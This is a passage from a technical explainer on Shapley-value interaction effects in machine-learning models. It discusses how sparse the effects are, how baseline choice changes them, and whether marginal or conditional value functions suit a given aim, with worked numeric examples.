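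This score compares net totals, so it can be high even when most effects are not shared. If the shared effects add up to 3, and the others are +10 and −9, the score is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. By count, a model had between 2 and 22 shared effects per prediction and between 58 and 78 that were not shared. The researchers also chose target words to which both models gave a high probability, so the models' outputs already agreed to some extent.

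Earlier results for small networks were less uniform. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their initial parameters. The overlap between the paired networks' effects was 0.25 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to between 0.45 and 0.63 when the training used inputs altered to mislead the networks.

Zhang's group interprets the effects that models do not share as noise, because these effects are usually complex and mostly cancel each other out. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on examples of a task. They found that the first thousand or so steps mainly removed these noise-like effects, and that continued training added new ones.

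This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the 50 to 150 effects are the primitive patterns a model uses for inference. If most of them are noise, an effect can be large enough to count without being a meaningful pattern. The noise-like effects are just as causal in the experimental sense, since they come from the same kind of contrast between outputs. The others differ in that they are simpler and recur in other models.

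### How the choice of inputs affects the result

Real prompts often contain far more than ten words, so the researchers had to select some. Lou and colleagues removed words with little meaning of their own, such as articles and prepositions, and chose ten of the rest at random. Zhang, Ren and Lou selected meaningful words or phrases by hand. For images, they divided an internal feature map into 25 blocks and varied the ten with the highest average activation.

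The other words or blocks stayed in place as a fixed background, so the resulting effects differ from the dividends of the same words in the full game, where everything outside the coalition is masked. In the three-input model, for example, the joint effect of A and B is 6 with C masked but 9 with C in the background. Each number is correct only for its own experiment.

Leaving most of the prompt in place may also make the outputs simpler, because masking ten words of a long prompt can leave enough context for the model to make much the same prediction. Masking everything might produce more complicated behaviour. If we find 100 effects among ten words, we cannot infer how many there are among a hundred words, which form about 10³⁰ coalitions.

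### How the fitting procedure affects the result

The later studies search for a short list of effects among the infinitely many that reproduce the outputs, rather than simply calculating dividends and counting them. Lou and colleagues choose the split between AND and OR effects that minimises the sum of the absolute effects, a standard way of favouring solutions with many values near zero. Zhang, Ren and Lou minimise the same sum.

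This is a reasonable way to find a short description if there is one, and it can't create one for every function. Ren, Gao and colleagues also define their effects as ordinary dividends, without OR effects, and still find that few are large, so the fit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But because of the fit, the reported numbers describe the shortest list the procedure could find, rather than a quantity that the outputs alone determine.

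The procedure also allows small errors. Lou and colleagues let each output shift by up to 1% of the difference between the full and the fully masked output. Zhang, Ren and Lou allow an error of 2% of the average difference. These errors can add up, because the dividend of k inputs adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If each output shifts by the 1% that Lou and colleagues allow, in the least favourable direction, the dividend of five inputs changes by 32% of the difference between the full and the fully masked output, and that of ten inputs by more than ten times that difference.

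The allowance is needed because small irregularities in the output grow in the same way, and without it the list would fill with effects of large coalitions that are little more than noise. But the allowance also makes it hard to tell whether a network lacks complex effects or the procedure has removed them. An analyst could find out by repeating the count with several tolerances and comparing the effects that remain.

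### Stability under small changes to the prompt

If the effects described the reasoning a model applies to a question, they should persist when the question's format changes but its meaning doesn't. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 open language models, using multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The words of the question and its options were the inputs, and the formatting was part of the fixed background.

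In one example, the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

Qin and colleagues call an effect unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. When the model gave different answers to the two formats, only 3% to 7% of the large effects were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large effects were unstable. Effects involving few words were the most stable. Effects were also more stable overall in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

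Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal patterns are unreliable in a way that can't be seen from the final answers. Some of this instability may come from the decomposition itself. If a new format shifts each output independently by a small random amount, the typical shift in the dividend of a coalition of k inputs is √(2ᵏ) times as large, which is twice as large for a pair and 32 times for ten inputs. This would make the effects of large coalitions the least stable, as Qin and colleagues observed. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare the changes in the effects with the changes in the outputs on the same masked inputs.

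The effects are still causal in the experimental sense under either explanation, because each format is a separate experiment with its own outputs. But effects that change with capitalization are poor evidence that the model applies a stable rule to the question.

### Evidence from other groups

All the counts in the table come from Zhang's laboratory and its co-authors. Qin and colleagues, at a different university, Tongji, also found that the largest 3% to 5% of effects were enough to approximate the outputs closely. However, their study is not clearly independent, because its corresponding author, Wen Shen, co-wrote the 2024 proof.

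Researchers outside the laboratory, including Justin Kang and Landon Butler, have developed faster algorithms for finding important interactions. According to Lou and colleagues, these algorithms exploit sparsity. When only K effects matter, one of them needs a number of steps proportional to nK log n, rather than a number that doubles with each input. These algorithms also assume that few effects matter, but an algorithm designed to find a few large effects does not by itself measure how much it leaves out.

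The 99.7% figure comes from masked inputs that the fitting procedure had already used. A more direct test would be to estimate the effects from some of the masked inputs and use them to predict the outputs on the rest. Accurate predictions would be stronger evidence that the network's response to masking is simple, because a procedure that favours short lists of effects could not produce them if the outputs had no simple structure.

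## How the choice of baseline changes the effects

A player in one of Shapley's games can stay out of a coalition, but a network needs a value for every input, so the analyst chooses baseline values to replace the inputs outside a coalition S. The output v(S) can depend on these values for every coalition except the full one. Changing the baseline can therefore change the number and size of the effects and which inputs they involve.

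Dividends match outputs exactly for every baseline, as Ren and colleagues note in their paper on sparse concepts, so the match does not help in choosing one. They also acknowledge that the number of large effects depends on the baseline as well as on the network.

### What fixed baselines leave in and add

Sundararajan and Najmi call the version with one fixed replacement per input Baseline Shapley. It gives zero to any input that the model never uses, whatever the baseline, such as seven of the ten features in their linear model of diabetes progression. In a linear model, the attribution for each feature used is its coefficient times the difference between its actual value and the baseline, so changing the baseline can change even the attribution's sign.

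Zero is the simplest baseline, but its meaning depends on the units. Sundararajan and Najmi hold that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit should leave its attribution unchanged. Using zero on both scales would violate this condition, since 0°F is about −18°C. In images, zero usually means black. If a handwritten digit is white on black, masking the background with black changes nothing, so the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 gets no credit. Any fixed baseline gives no credit to inputs that already equal it. In a colour photograph, however, black patches add content. Ren and colleagues, in their paper on representing absent inputs, warn that several patches together can look like a black line, which the network may respond to as a new pattern.

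A mean baseline can also create edges that were not in the picture, because it fills patches with grey. In a table, the mean may be a value that no record contains, such as 0.7 for a yes-or-no question.

Blurring avoids hard edges but removes only fine detail, so colours and rough shapes remain. Suppose that a bird's forehead, eyes and beak add 6 units to the score for "bird" only in combination, and that a blurred forehead preserves a third of this effect. The dividend of all three parts is then 4, and the other 2 units appear as a separate effect of the eyes and beak. The forehead receives 4/3 and the other two parts receive 7/3 each. If masking removed the forehead completely, each part would receive 2.

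### A product with two sets of baselines

Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), where x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, so the output is w. Their first pair of baselines is 2 and 3, and their second is 1 and 1. The last row of this table adds a mixed case:

| Baselines for p and q | I(none) | I(p) | I(q) | I(pq) | Attribution to p | Attribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
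| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | w/2 | w/2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2w | −4w | −3w | 6w | −w | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | −2w | 0 | 3w | −w/2 | 3w/2 |

With baselines 2 and 3, masking either input makes the product zero, so the only effect is a joint one, and each input gets half of it. With baselines 1 and 1, the output is 2w when both inputs are masked, −2w when only p is present and −w when only q is present. The dividend of p is then −2w − 2w = −4w, that of q is −w − 2w = −3w, and that of the pair is w + 2w + w + 2w = 6w. Each input gets half of the joint effect, so the Shapley value is −4w + 3w = −w for p and −3w + 3w = 0 for q.

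The extra effects come from multiplying out the same formula around a different starting point. If u and t are the distances of x_p and x_q from a baseline of 1, the function is

w(u − 1)(t − 2) = w(ut − 2u − t + 2).

At u = 2 and t = 3, the four terms are 6w, −4w, −3w and 2w, which are the four dividends.

The attributions −w and 0, which Ren and colleagues call incorrect, correctly divide a different quantity, because the output now falls from 2w to w instead of rising from 0 to w. The dispute is therefore partly about which change to explain. That doesn't account for the whole discrepancy, because with baselines 2 and 1 the output again rises from 0 to w, yet p receives −w/2 and q receives 3w/2.

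### How wrong baselines multiply effects

Two theorems extend the example to a product of any number of inputs, f = w Π (x_j − δ_j). Ren and colleagues treat δ_j as the correct baseline for input j, because setting x_j to δ_j makes the product zero. They prove that if m of the s inputs in the product have an incorrect baseline, the function appears to contain up to 2ᵐ effects instead of one. Of these, (m choose k − s + m) involve exactly k inputs.

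Both results follow from a formula for the dividends of a product. If b_j is the baseline in use, the dividend of a coalition T is

I(T) = w Π (x_j − b_j) Π (b_j − δ_j),

where the first product runs over the inputs in T and the second over the inputs outside it. An input with a correct baseline has b_j − δ_j = 0, so any coalition that leaves it out has a dividend of zero. Every remaining effect includes all the inputs with correct baselines, while each of the m others can be in or out.

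Ren and colleagues check this on the product of five inputs that all equal 1. With a baseline of 0, there is one effect of size 1, and each input receives 0.2. With a baseline of 0.5, each of the 32 coalitions, including the empty one, has a dividend of 1/32, and each input receives (1 − 1/32)/5, or about 0.194. The attributions hardly change, even though the effects are completely different.

According to the theorems, a bad baseline can turn one effect into many. Choosing a baseline by how few effects it produces relies on the converse, that a long list of effects is a sign of a bad baseline. The theorems establish this converse only for functions known to be a single product. A network may respond to many different combinations, so its list of effects could be long even with a good baseline.

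### A measure of what masking leaves over

Ren and colleagues also compared baselines on trained image classifiers, using a ratio they call R. They divided each image into 64 cells, masked some of them at random and added up the absolute sizes of the effects in the masked image. From this they subtracted the total for an image of white noise, which they regard as unavoidable, and divided the result by the total for the original image. R rises if masking leaves old effects in place or creates new ones, so lower is better. The averages cover 20 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 20 from CIFAR-10:

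| Replacement for masked cells | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional (values likely given the visible cells) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean is the best of the three simple baselines on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a baseline that works well on one data set may not work well on another.

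The value of 1.17 is puzzling because R could not exceed 1 if Ren and colleagues had measured the effects in a masked image with the same baseline that they used to mask it. Every effect involving a masked cell would be exactly zero, and every other effect would be unchanged. They must have either used a different baseline to measure the effects or made errors in estimating them. Estimation is unavoidable because 64 cells form about 10¹⁹ coalitions, too many to evaluate. Small differences in R therefore deserve little weight.

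### Learning the baseline that gives the fewest effects

The last row of the table comes from a method that searches for the baseline with the simplest set of effects. Ideally, it would minimise the total number of effects above some threshold across many samples. Counting them all would take too long, so Ren and colleagues penalise the absolute marginal contributions of inputs to small coalitions. These contributions include only effects that involve few inputs, and they argue that bad baselines create such effects by breaking up effects of many inputs. The search took about an hour for a network with 12 tabular inputs and nearly four hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

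The low R of the learned baselines is weak evidence in their favour. R is the sum of absolute effects, and the method selects baselines that make many of those effects small, so it should produce a low R whether or not its baselines represent absence.

Choosing a baseline for simplicity also requires a constraint. For a single sample, the simplest baseline is the sample itself, which is useless because masking then changes nothing and every effect except the constant is zero. Sharing one baseline among many samples prevents this, and in the paper on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues also keep the learned values close to the mean. Even so, if an input only adds a term ax to the output, the sum of its absolute effects across samples is smallest when the baseline is the median of x. The median is a sensible point of comparison, but nothing in the model makes it represent the absence of x.

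Ren and colleagues defend their criterion with Occam's razor, saying that the simplest set of effects may represent the essence of the network's logic. Occam's razor usually applies to competing explanations of the same observations. But each baseline produces different masked inputs, and therefore different observations, which its own set of dividends fits perfectly.

There can also be a tie for the simplest account. Ren and colleagues mention a function in which one input has two equally good baselines. Without a separate additive term, it is

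y = (a − 0.5)(b − 3)(c + 2) + (a + 0.5)(d − 3)(e + 2).

The baseline for a can be 0.5, which removes the first product, or −0.5, which removes the second. Suppose a = 0, b = d = 4 and c = e = −1, and the other four inputs have the baselines that make their factors zero. Either choice then produces three effects, with absolute sizes of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and an output of 0 both when every input is masked and when every input is present. Yet the Shapley value of a is −1/3 with the first baseline and +1/3 with the second. Because the two sets of effects are equally simple, we can't use simplicity to decide whether a raised or lowered the output.

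A stronger defence would use evidence from inside the model. If a network had a unit that subtracted 2 from x_p and multiplied the result by something else, that unit would contribute nothing at x_p = 2. An analyst would then have a reason that doesn't depend on counting effects to treat 2 as the neutral value.

### Tests against known answers

Ren and colleagues also tested the learned baselines on formulas. They counted a learned value as correct if it was closer to the right one of two possible values than to the wrong one. About 98% were correct on 100 functions they generated, and 87% to 92% were correct on functions from an earlier paper by Tsang and colleagues. Ren and colleagues could assign a correct baseline to only 61 of the 92 inputs in the earlier paper's functions, because some inputs did not interact with others and some needed different baselines for different effects.

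The answers counted as correct in these tests partly assume the principle being tested. For example, the function 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) contains two effects if the baseline of x₄ is 1. Multiplied out, it is 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, which contains three effects if all the baselines are 0. Ren and colleagues choose the first description because it is shorter. When x₃ is 1 and x₄ is 0, they therefore count −0.75 for each of these inputs as correct. The zero baseline gives −1.5 for x₃ and 0 for x₄, which they count as an error. On functions like this, the learned baselines gave correct Shapley values for 100% of inputs, compared with 83% for zero and 73% for the mean. This shows that the method finds the shorter description, but not whether that description is the right one.

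A classifier for handwritten digits, built manually from a known rule, provides a somewhat more independent test. The rule selected pixels that were bright in the average image of a digit, and the correct attributions gave all the selected pixels equal credit. Learned baselines gave 96.8% of pixels the correct Shapley value, compared with about 93% for the alternatives. When the rule also required the pixel to be bright in the image itself, the advantage almost disappeared, with learned baselines scoring 90.87% and the others between 90.82% and 90.86%.

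### Baselines for words and tokens

A language model receives each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers have represented missing tokens in several ways. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), from Zhang's group, replaces the embedding of each absent token with that of a special token, such as the one BERT places at the start of a text for classification. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses the padding token, which fills unused space when texts differ in length. Qin and colleagues chose one mask token for each of their 50 models.

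A model's training determines whether such a token means "nothing here". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on many examples in which a mask token stands in for missing text. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the preceding ones, have no such trained baseline. For them, a padding token or an embedding of zeros is an unfamiliar input and does not signal missing information. Qin and colleagues' models include the Llama and Qwen families, which are autoregressive, so this applies to many of their measurements.

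Some methods delete words instead of replacing them. *TabSHAP* (2026), which works on tables written as text, deletes a whole field, including its label, because masking a single token, such as the "5" in "Age: 50", could leave the model with an invalid age of 0. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the model's response to an empty string as the output with no inputs. Deletion avoids strange tokens, but the remaining text can have a new meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which means the opposite.

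Few studies compare baselines directly. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on sequences of only mask tokens or only padding, on the principle that a baseline should produce an output near zero. At 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, and at 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. For a single token, neither was close to zero (1.36 and 1.40). By this test, the mask token is the better baseline for longer texts, but an output of zero does not prove that a baseline removes every effect. In the product example, baselines 2 and 1 also give an output of zero when both inputs are masked, yet they produce a spurious effect of −2w.

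To test explanations, *SyntaxShap* (2024) removed unimportant tokens either by blocking the model's attention to them or by replacing them with random tokens. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2, explanations scored slightly worse with random tokens, but the ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same. These results are reassuring for anyone choosing between methods, but they do not show that individual effects are equally stable. In the product of five inputs, a new baseline turned one effect into 32 while each attribution moved by less than 0.01.

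## Averaging over absent inputs with or without their correlations

Analysts often replace absent inputs with values drawn from the data, rather than with a fixed baseline, and average the model's output over them. They must decide whether the replacements should fit the inputs that remain. To mask an applicant's savings while keeping their high income, a bank could draw savings from all its applicants or only from those with a similar income. If income and savings are correlated, the two procedures can produce different effects and attributions.

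### The conditional and marginal value functions

The conditional value function averages the model over the absent inputs using their distribution given the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal value function draws the absent inputs without regard to the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

Here E stands for an average, X for a random record from the data, and x_S for the actual values of the inputs in S.

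Suppose a bank has 10,000 records, and income is the only present input, with a value of $50,000. For the conditional version, the analyst averages the model's outputs over the records with an income of $50,000. For the marginal version, the analyst sets income to $50,000 in all 10,000 records and averages the model's outputs over the altered records.

The two versions give the same value when every input is absent and when every input is present, so their attributions add up to the same total. If the inputs are independent, the two versions also give the same value for every other coalition.

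The marginal version keeps the correlations among the absent inputs, because it takes their values from the same record. Datta, Sen and Zick, who applied the Shapley value to models in 2016, drew each absent input separately, which breaks those correlations as well. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can change the sum of the attributions. Suppose f = x₁x₂ and the two inputs are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. The average output is 1/2 if the analyst draws whole records but 1/4 if the analyst draws each input separately. When both inputs are 1, the attributions therefore add up to 1/2 with whole records and 3/4 with separate draws.

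Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The name "marginal" avoids an ambiguity, because "intervention" can mean two things. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) writes the marginal version with Pearl's do-operator, meaning that the analyst breaks the dependence between the present inputs and the rest. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operator for changing a real variable, and its "feature intervention effect" is the resulting change in a real outcome. Typing a higher income into the bank's software is an intervention in the first sense, while giving the applicant a raise is one in the second.

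The SHAP software added to the confusion because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but computed the marginal one, which they justified as an approximation for nearly independent inputs.

### A model that uses only one input

Let f = x₁, and let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. The average output is 0. For the observed input, x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1.

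| Version | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | I(1) | I(2) | I(1, 2) | Attribution to 1 | Attribution to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The versions differ only when input 2 is present and input 1 is absent. Input 1 still averages 0 in the marginal version, but its expected value rises to 0.8 in the conditional version because records with x₂ = 1 tend to have a high x₁. Input 2 therefore has an effect of 0.8 on its own in the conditional version. Once input 1 is present, input 2 adds nothing, so the pair has a combination effect of −0.8, and splitting this equally subtracts 0.4 from each input's attribution.

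The model does not use input 2 and contains no interaction, yet the conditional version credits two-fifths of the output to input 2 and creates a joint effect. In terms of OR effects, either input can supply the same 0.8 units of information about the output, and input 1 supplies another 0.2. Like the unused input X₃ in the variance example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, input 2 gets credit for what it reveals about the output. Changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed never changes the output, so the claim by Zhang's group that dividends capture causality between a network's inputs and its output cannot hold for conditional dividends.

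If x₂ were −1 instead of 1, the conditional attributions would be 1.4 and −0.4. An observer who knew only input 2 would expect an output of −0.8, so input 1 would receive extra credit for the actual output of 1.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional attribution for any linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

φ(1) = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

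The marginal version gives only β₁x₁. Subtracting the conditional outputs for single inputs from the full output gives the pair a dividend of −ρ(β₂x₁ + β₁x₂). Even a linear model therefore usually appears to have a joint effect when its inputs are correlated.

The marginal version still depends partly on the data. With the same two inputs at 1, let f = x₁x₂. The average output is 0.8, the correlation. In the marginal version, revealing input 1 lowers the expected output to 0, because input 2 is averaged independently of input 1 and has a mean of 0. The dividends are −0.8 for each input and 1.8 for the pair. In the conditional version they are 0, 0 and 0.2. Each input receives 0.1 either way, but the dividends are very different, and the −0.8 in the marginal version comes from the correlation in the data as well as from the model.

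### Why setting an input breaks its correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a causal argument:

1. The features of a real object and the inputs of an algorithm are different variables. An applicant has an income, and the bank's software has an income field. The two are normally equal because someone copies one into the other.
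2. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real features. The output here is the number the software returns, not whether the applicant eventually repays.
3. To measure the effect of some inputs, the analyst sets them to chosen values. This cuts their link to the real features and so breaks their correlation with the other inputs. Typing $50,000 into the income field does not change the savings field.
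4. The other inputs still copy their real features, so they keep their usual joint distribution.

The expected output after the intervention is then

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

which is the marginal value function. The analyst needs no knowledge of how income and savings affect each other in the world.

Conditioning gives a different answer because it keeps the correlations between inputs, which also make simple comparisons misleading in other fields. If education raises both income and savings, applicants with high incomes also tend to have high savings. The model's average output for them therefore reflects both inputs, even though the analyst selected them by income alone.

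Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee computed the right quantity but described it as an approximation of the wrong one, the conditional average. On this view, researchers who replaced it with better estimates of the conditional average made SHAP worse.

They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the difference between the input and its mean. They used simulated correlated data with 3 and 10 inputs, and smartphone measurements from which they repeatedly chose three features to predict a fourth. The marginal attributions were closer to the correct ones than the conditional attributions were. But the marginal Shapley value of a linear model equals what they defined as correct, so any error in it came from estimation. The experiments therefore measure how far the conditional attributions depart from the marginal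 ones and can't show which are right.

Rozenfeld adds an argument against the conditional version. With two inputs, its attributions are the average of two causal accounts, one in which input 1 influences input 2 and one in which input 2 influences input 1. In the example f = x₁, these accounts give attributions of (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), which average to (0.6, 0.4). He concludes that the conditional version infers causation from correlation. But these are also the credits for the two orders of arrival, and they can describe what an observer learns from each input in turn, which requires no causal link between the inputs. His objection therefore applies to reading conditional attributions as effects, but not to reading them as information.

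### Combinations of inputs that never occur

An argument for the conditional version is that the marginal version creates unrealistic records. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's inputs include age and whether a person has a driver's licence. Drawing the two separately produces 12-year-olds with driver's licences. The training data contained no such people, so training did not constrain the model's output for them.

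Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland made this objection in work on risk management. As Sarpong and Commey summarise it, the marginal version can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large attributions because it evaluates the model far from real data. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed on-manifold Shapley values, where the manifold is the set of input combinations that can occur. They train a separate generative model to fill in the absent inputs with values that fit the present ones.

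A small example illustrates how much the impossible combinations can matter. Suppose that two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is the distribution that Janzing and colleagues use in their own example of f = x₁. All four models below return 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so no real record can distinguish them. The attributions are for a record where both inputs are 1:

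| Model | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5, −5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The marginal version gives the models different attributions because their outputs differ on records that never occur. The attributions of 5.5 and −5 add up to a difference of only 1/2. They would still be useful to an engineer, because the last model would return 11 if a fault set the second input to 0. A researcher who wants to know what can be inferred about the output from the inputs has no reason to treat the four models differently.

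Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can exploit the same dependence to hide discrimination from SHAP's attributions, by training a model to discriminate on real records but not on the artificial ones that SHAP creates. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists both this manipulation and the sensitivity to unrealistic inputs among the known weaknesses of SHAP.

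Defenders of the marginal version reply that the model does return an output for a 12-year-old driver, and that this output is a fact about the model. Rozenfeld regards poor extrapolation as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce, whereas he thinks the conditional version makes a basic error. More data would help with rare combinations, but for impossible ones an analyst would have to restrict the model or leave those records out.

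The conditional version also has practical problems. The analyst must estimate how the absent inputs vary for every possible set of present ones. The obvious method is to average over the records that match the present values, but continuous measurements rarely match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in the record being explained is unique, any single input identifies that record. The first input added then receives the whole difference between the record's output and the average output, and all the inputs get equal attributions regardless of the model.

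They found that a tiny amount of noise would produce this result in their diabetes data. Averaging over similar records instead of identical ones avoids it, but the attributions then depend on how similar the records have to be. Aas and colleagues instead assumed particular forms for the distribution, such as a multivariate normal, or gave more weight to more similar records. So the conditional version relies on the analyst's estimate of the data's distribution instead of the model's behaviour on unrealistic records, and that estimate can also be wrong.

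### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues hold that the right version depends on the aim. They recommend the marginal version for being "true to the model" and the conditional version for being "true to the data".

The researchers illustrate the difference with health survey records from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. It did not use body mass index, so body mass index received no credit in the marginal version. It did receive credit in the conditional version because it is correlated with the other inputs. Their importance fell when the researchers added body mass index to the list of inputs to be credited.

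Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such credit could lead fairness auditors to conclude wrongly that a model uses a protected characteristic. Chen and colleagues see an advantage, since the credit could expose a model that relies on substitutes for a characteristic its developers excluded.

In their first main experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending platform, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

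This result follows almost entirely from the experiment's design. In a logistic regression, setting an input to its average changes the log odds by exactly the coefficient times the distance from the average. That is the marginal Shapley value when the attributions divide the log odds, so no other ranking could do better on this test. The experiment still usefully shows how badly conditional attributions can mislead someone who wants to change a model's output. Applicants cannot use it to decide what to do, because they cannot change some inputs, such as age, and changing others could have side effects.

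The second experiment used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues selected 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding random noise to the summed activity of those genes. They trained a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. Counting from the top down to each position, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 selected genes than the marginal ranking, and both were better than chance.

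The conditional version did better here because a Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, some of which may be true causes. The marginal version gives the dropped genes no credit, while the conditional version credits them for their correlation with the genes that remain. But it also credits correlated genes that have no influence on the response. The ranking can suggest groups of genes for further tests, but the correlations alone cannot identify the causes within a group.

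Chen and colleagues also spread the credit another way, by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to share coefficients among correlated inputs, and using the marginal version. This recovered more true genes than the marginal version had with the Lasso, and did about as well as the conditional version. Fitting the new model took seconds, while computing the conditional version took six hours on a laptop. The experiment is therefore a reason to account for correlations when looking for causes, but only a weak reason to do so through the value function.

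### Uniqueness holds only for a fixed value function

The four axioms apply to any value function v, so both versions satisfy them. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness theorem therefore cannot justify a particular attribution for a model, since the analyst can choose among many value functions that give different results.

To get a uniqueness result for models, they restate the axioms as conditions on f. For example, an input that f does not use must get zero attribution, and if f never falls as an input rises, raising that input must not lower its attribution. They prove that for a given baseline, the Shapley value with fixed replacements is the only rule that meets a full set of such conditions. The marginal version satisfies several of these conditions because it averages over many baselines. The conditional version can violate them when inputs are correlated.

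One of their examples is f = 100x + y, where the only possible records, all equally likely, are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, yet the conditional attribution to y falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because learning that y = 0 guarantees that x = 1, which raises the expected output, whereas x may be 0 when y = 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that the conditional version violates linearity, which is additivity applied to models. Their example uses the functions y² and x on a record where both inputs are 5. Input y receives 22.5 for y² and 0 for x, but 13.25 for their sum. They leave x out of the game for y² and y out of the game for x. If both games include both inputs, y receives 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The violation comes from changing the list of inputs, just as adding body mass index changed the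 other attributions in the health survey. In the marginal version, adding an input that the model does not use never changes the other attributions.

Some restated axioms are more convincing than others. If f = x + y and both inputs equal 2, the model's symmetry suggests equal attributions. But suppose the inputs are independent and can only be 1 or 2. If x is 2 half the time and y is 2 nine times out of ten, x receives 0.5 and y receives 0.1 in both versions of the averaging. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the value further from its average does more to explain why the output differs from the average.

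### Reporting the choice

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist that would require researchers to state which value function they used, which data they drew replacements from and how many samples they took. For a marginal attribution on correlated data, researchers would also have to acknowledge that the model may have extrapolated. For models of tabular data, Sarpong and Commey suggest using the marginal version by default and discussing the conditional version where the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

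A reader who knows the value function can tell whether the 0.4 in the f = x₁ example means that the model uses input 2. Most loan applicants would not be able to work this out from the word "conditional". Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, in which the provider of an explanation must state in plain language what someone can and cannot conclude from it. This puts the burden on the provider, who has access to the model and can test whether an interpretation is correct.

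Neither proposal would make a marginal attribution a guide to acting on the world. Flaxman and colleagues note that the marginal version equals the do-operator only if every feature is a root node, meaning that nothing else in the causal graph influences it. This does not refute the argument of Janzing and colleagues, which concerns the software's input fields. Those fields meet the condition by construction, since changing one leaves the others unchanged. But real features often influence one another. For example, a higher income can lead to higher savings.

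Flaxman and colleagues illustrate this with a randomised marketing experiment in which only some customers received an e-mail. They added a column that copied the outcome, whether the customer visited a website, with some random noise. A classifier trained on the data relied heavily on this column, and SHAP ranked it as the most important feature. That ranking describes the classifier correctly, but changing the column would not make anyone visit the website. The choice of SHAP variant did not change this conclusion. Their own method, which they designed to estimate real-world effects, also gave the column a large effect.

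## When the inputs cause one another

The marginal value function measures the effect of typing a higher income into the bank's software. A raise could also increase the applicant's savings, so the analyst has to know how the inputs influence one another to find out how the raise would change the prediction.

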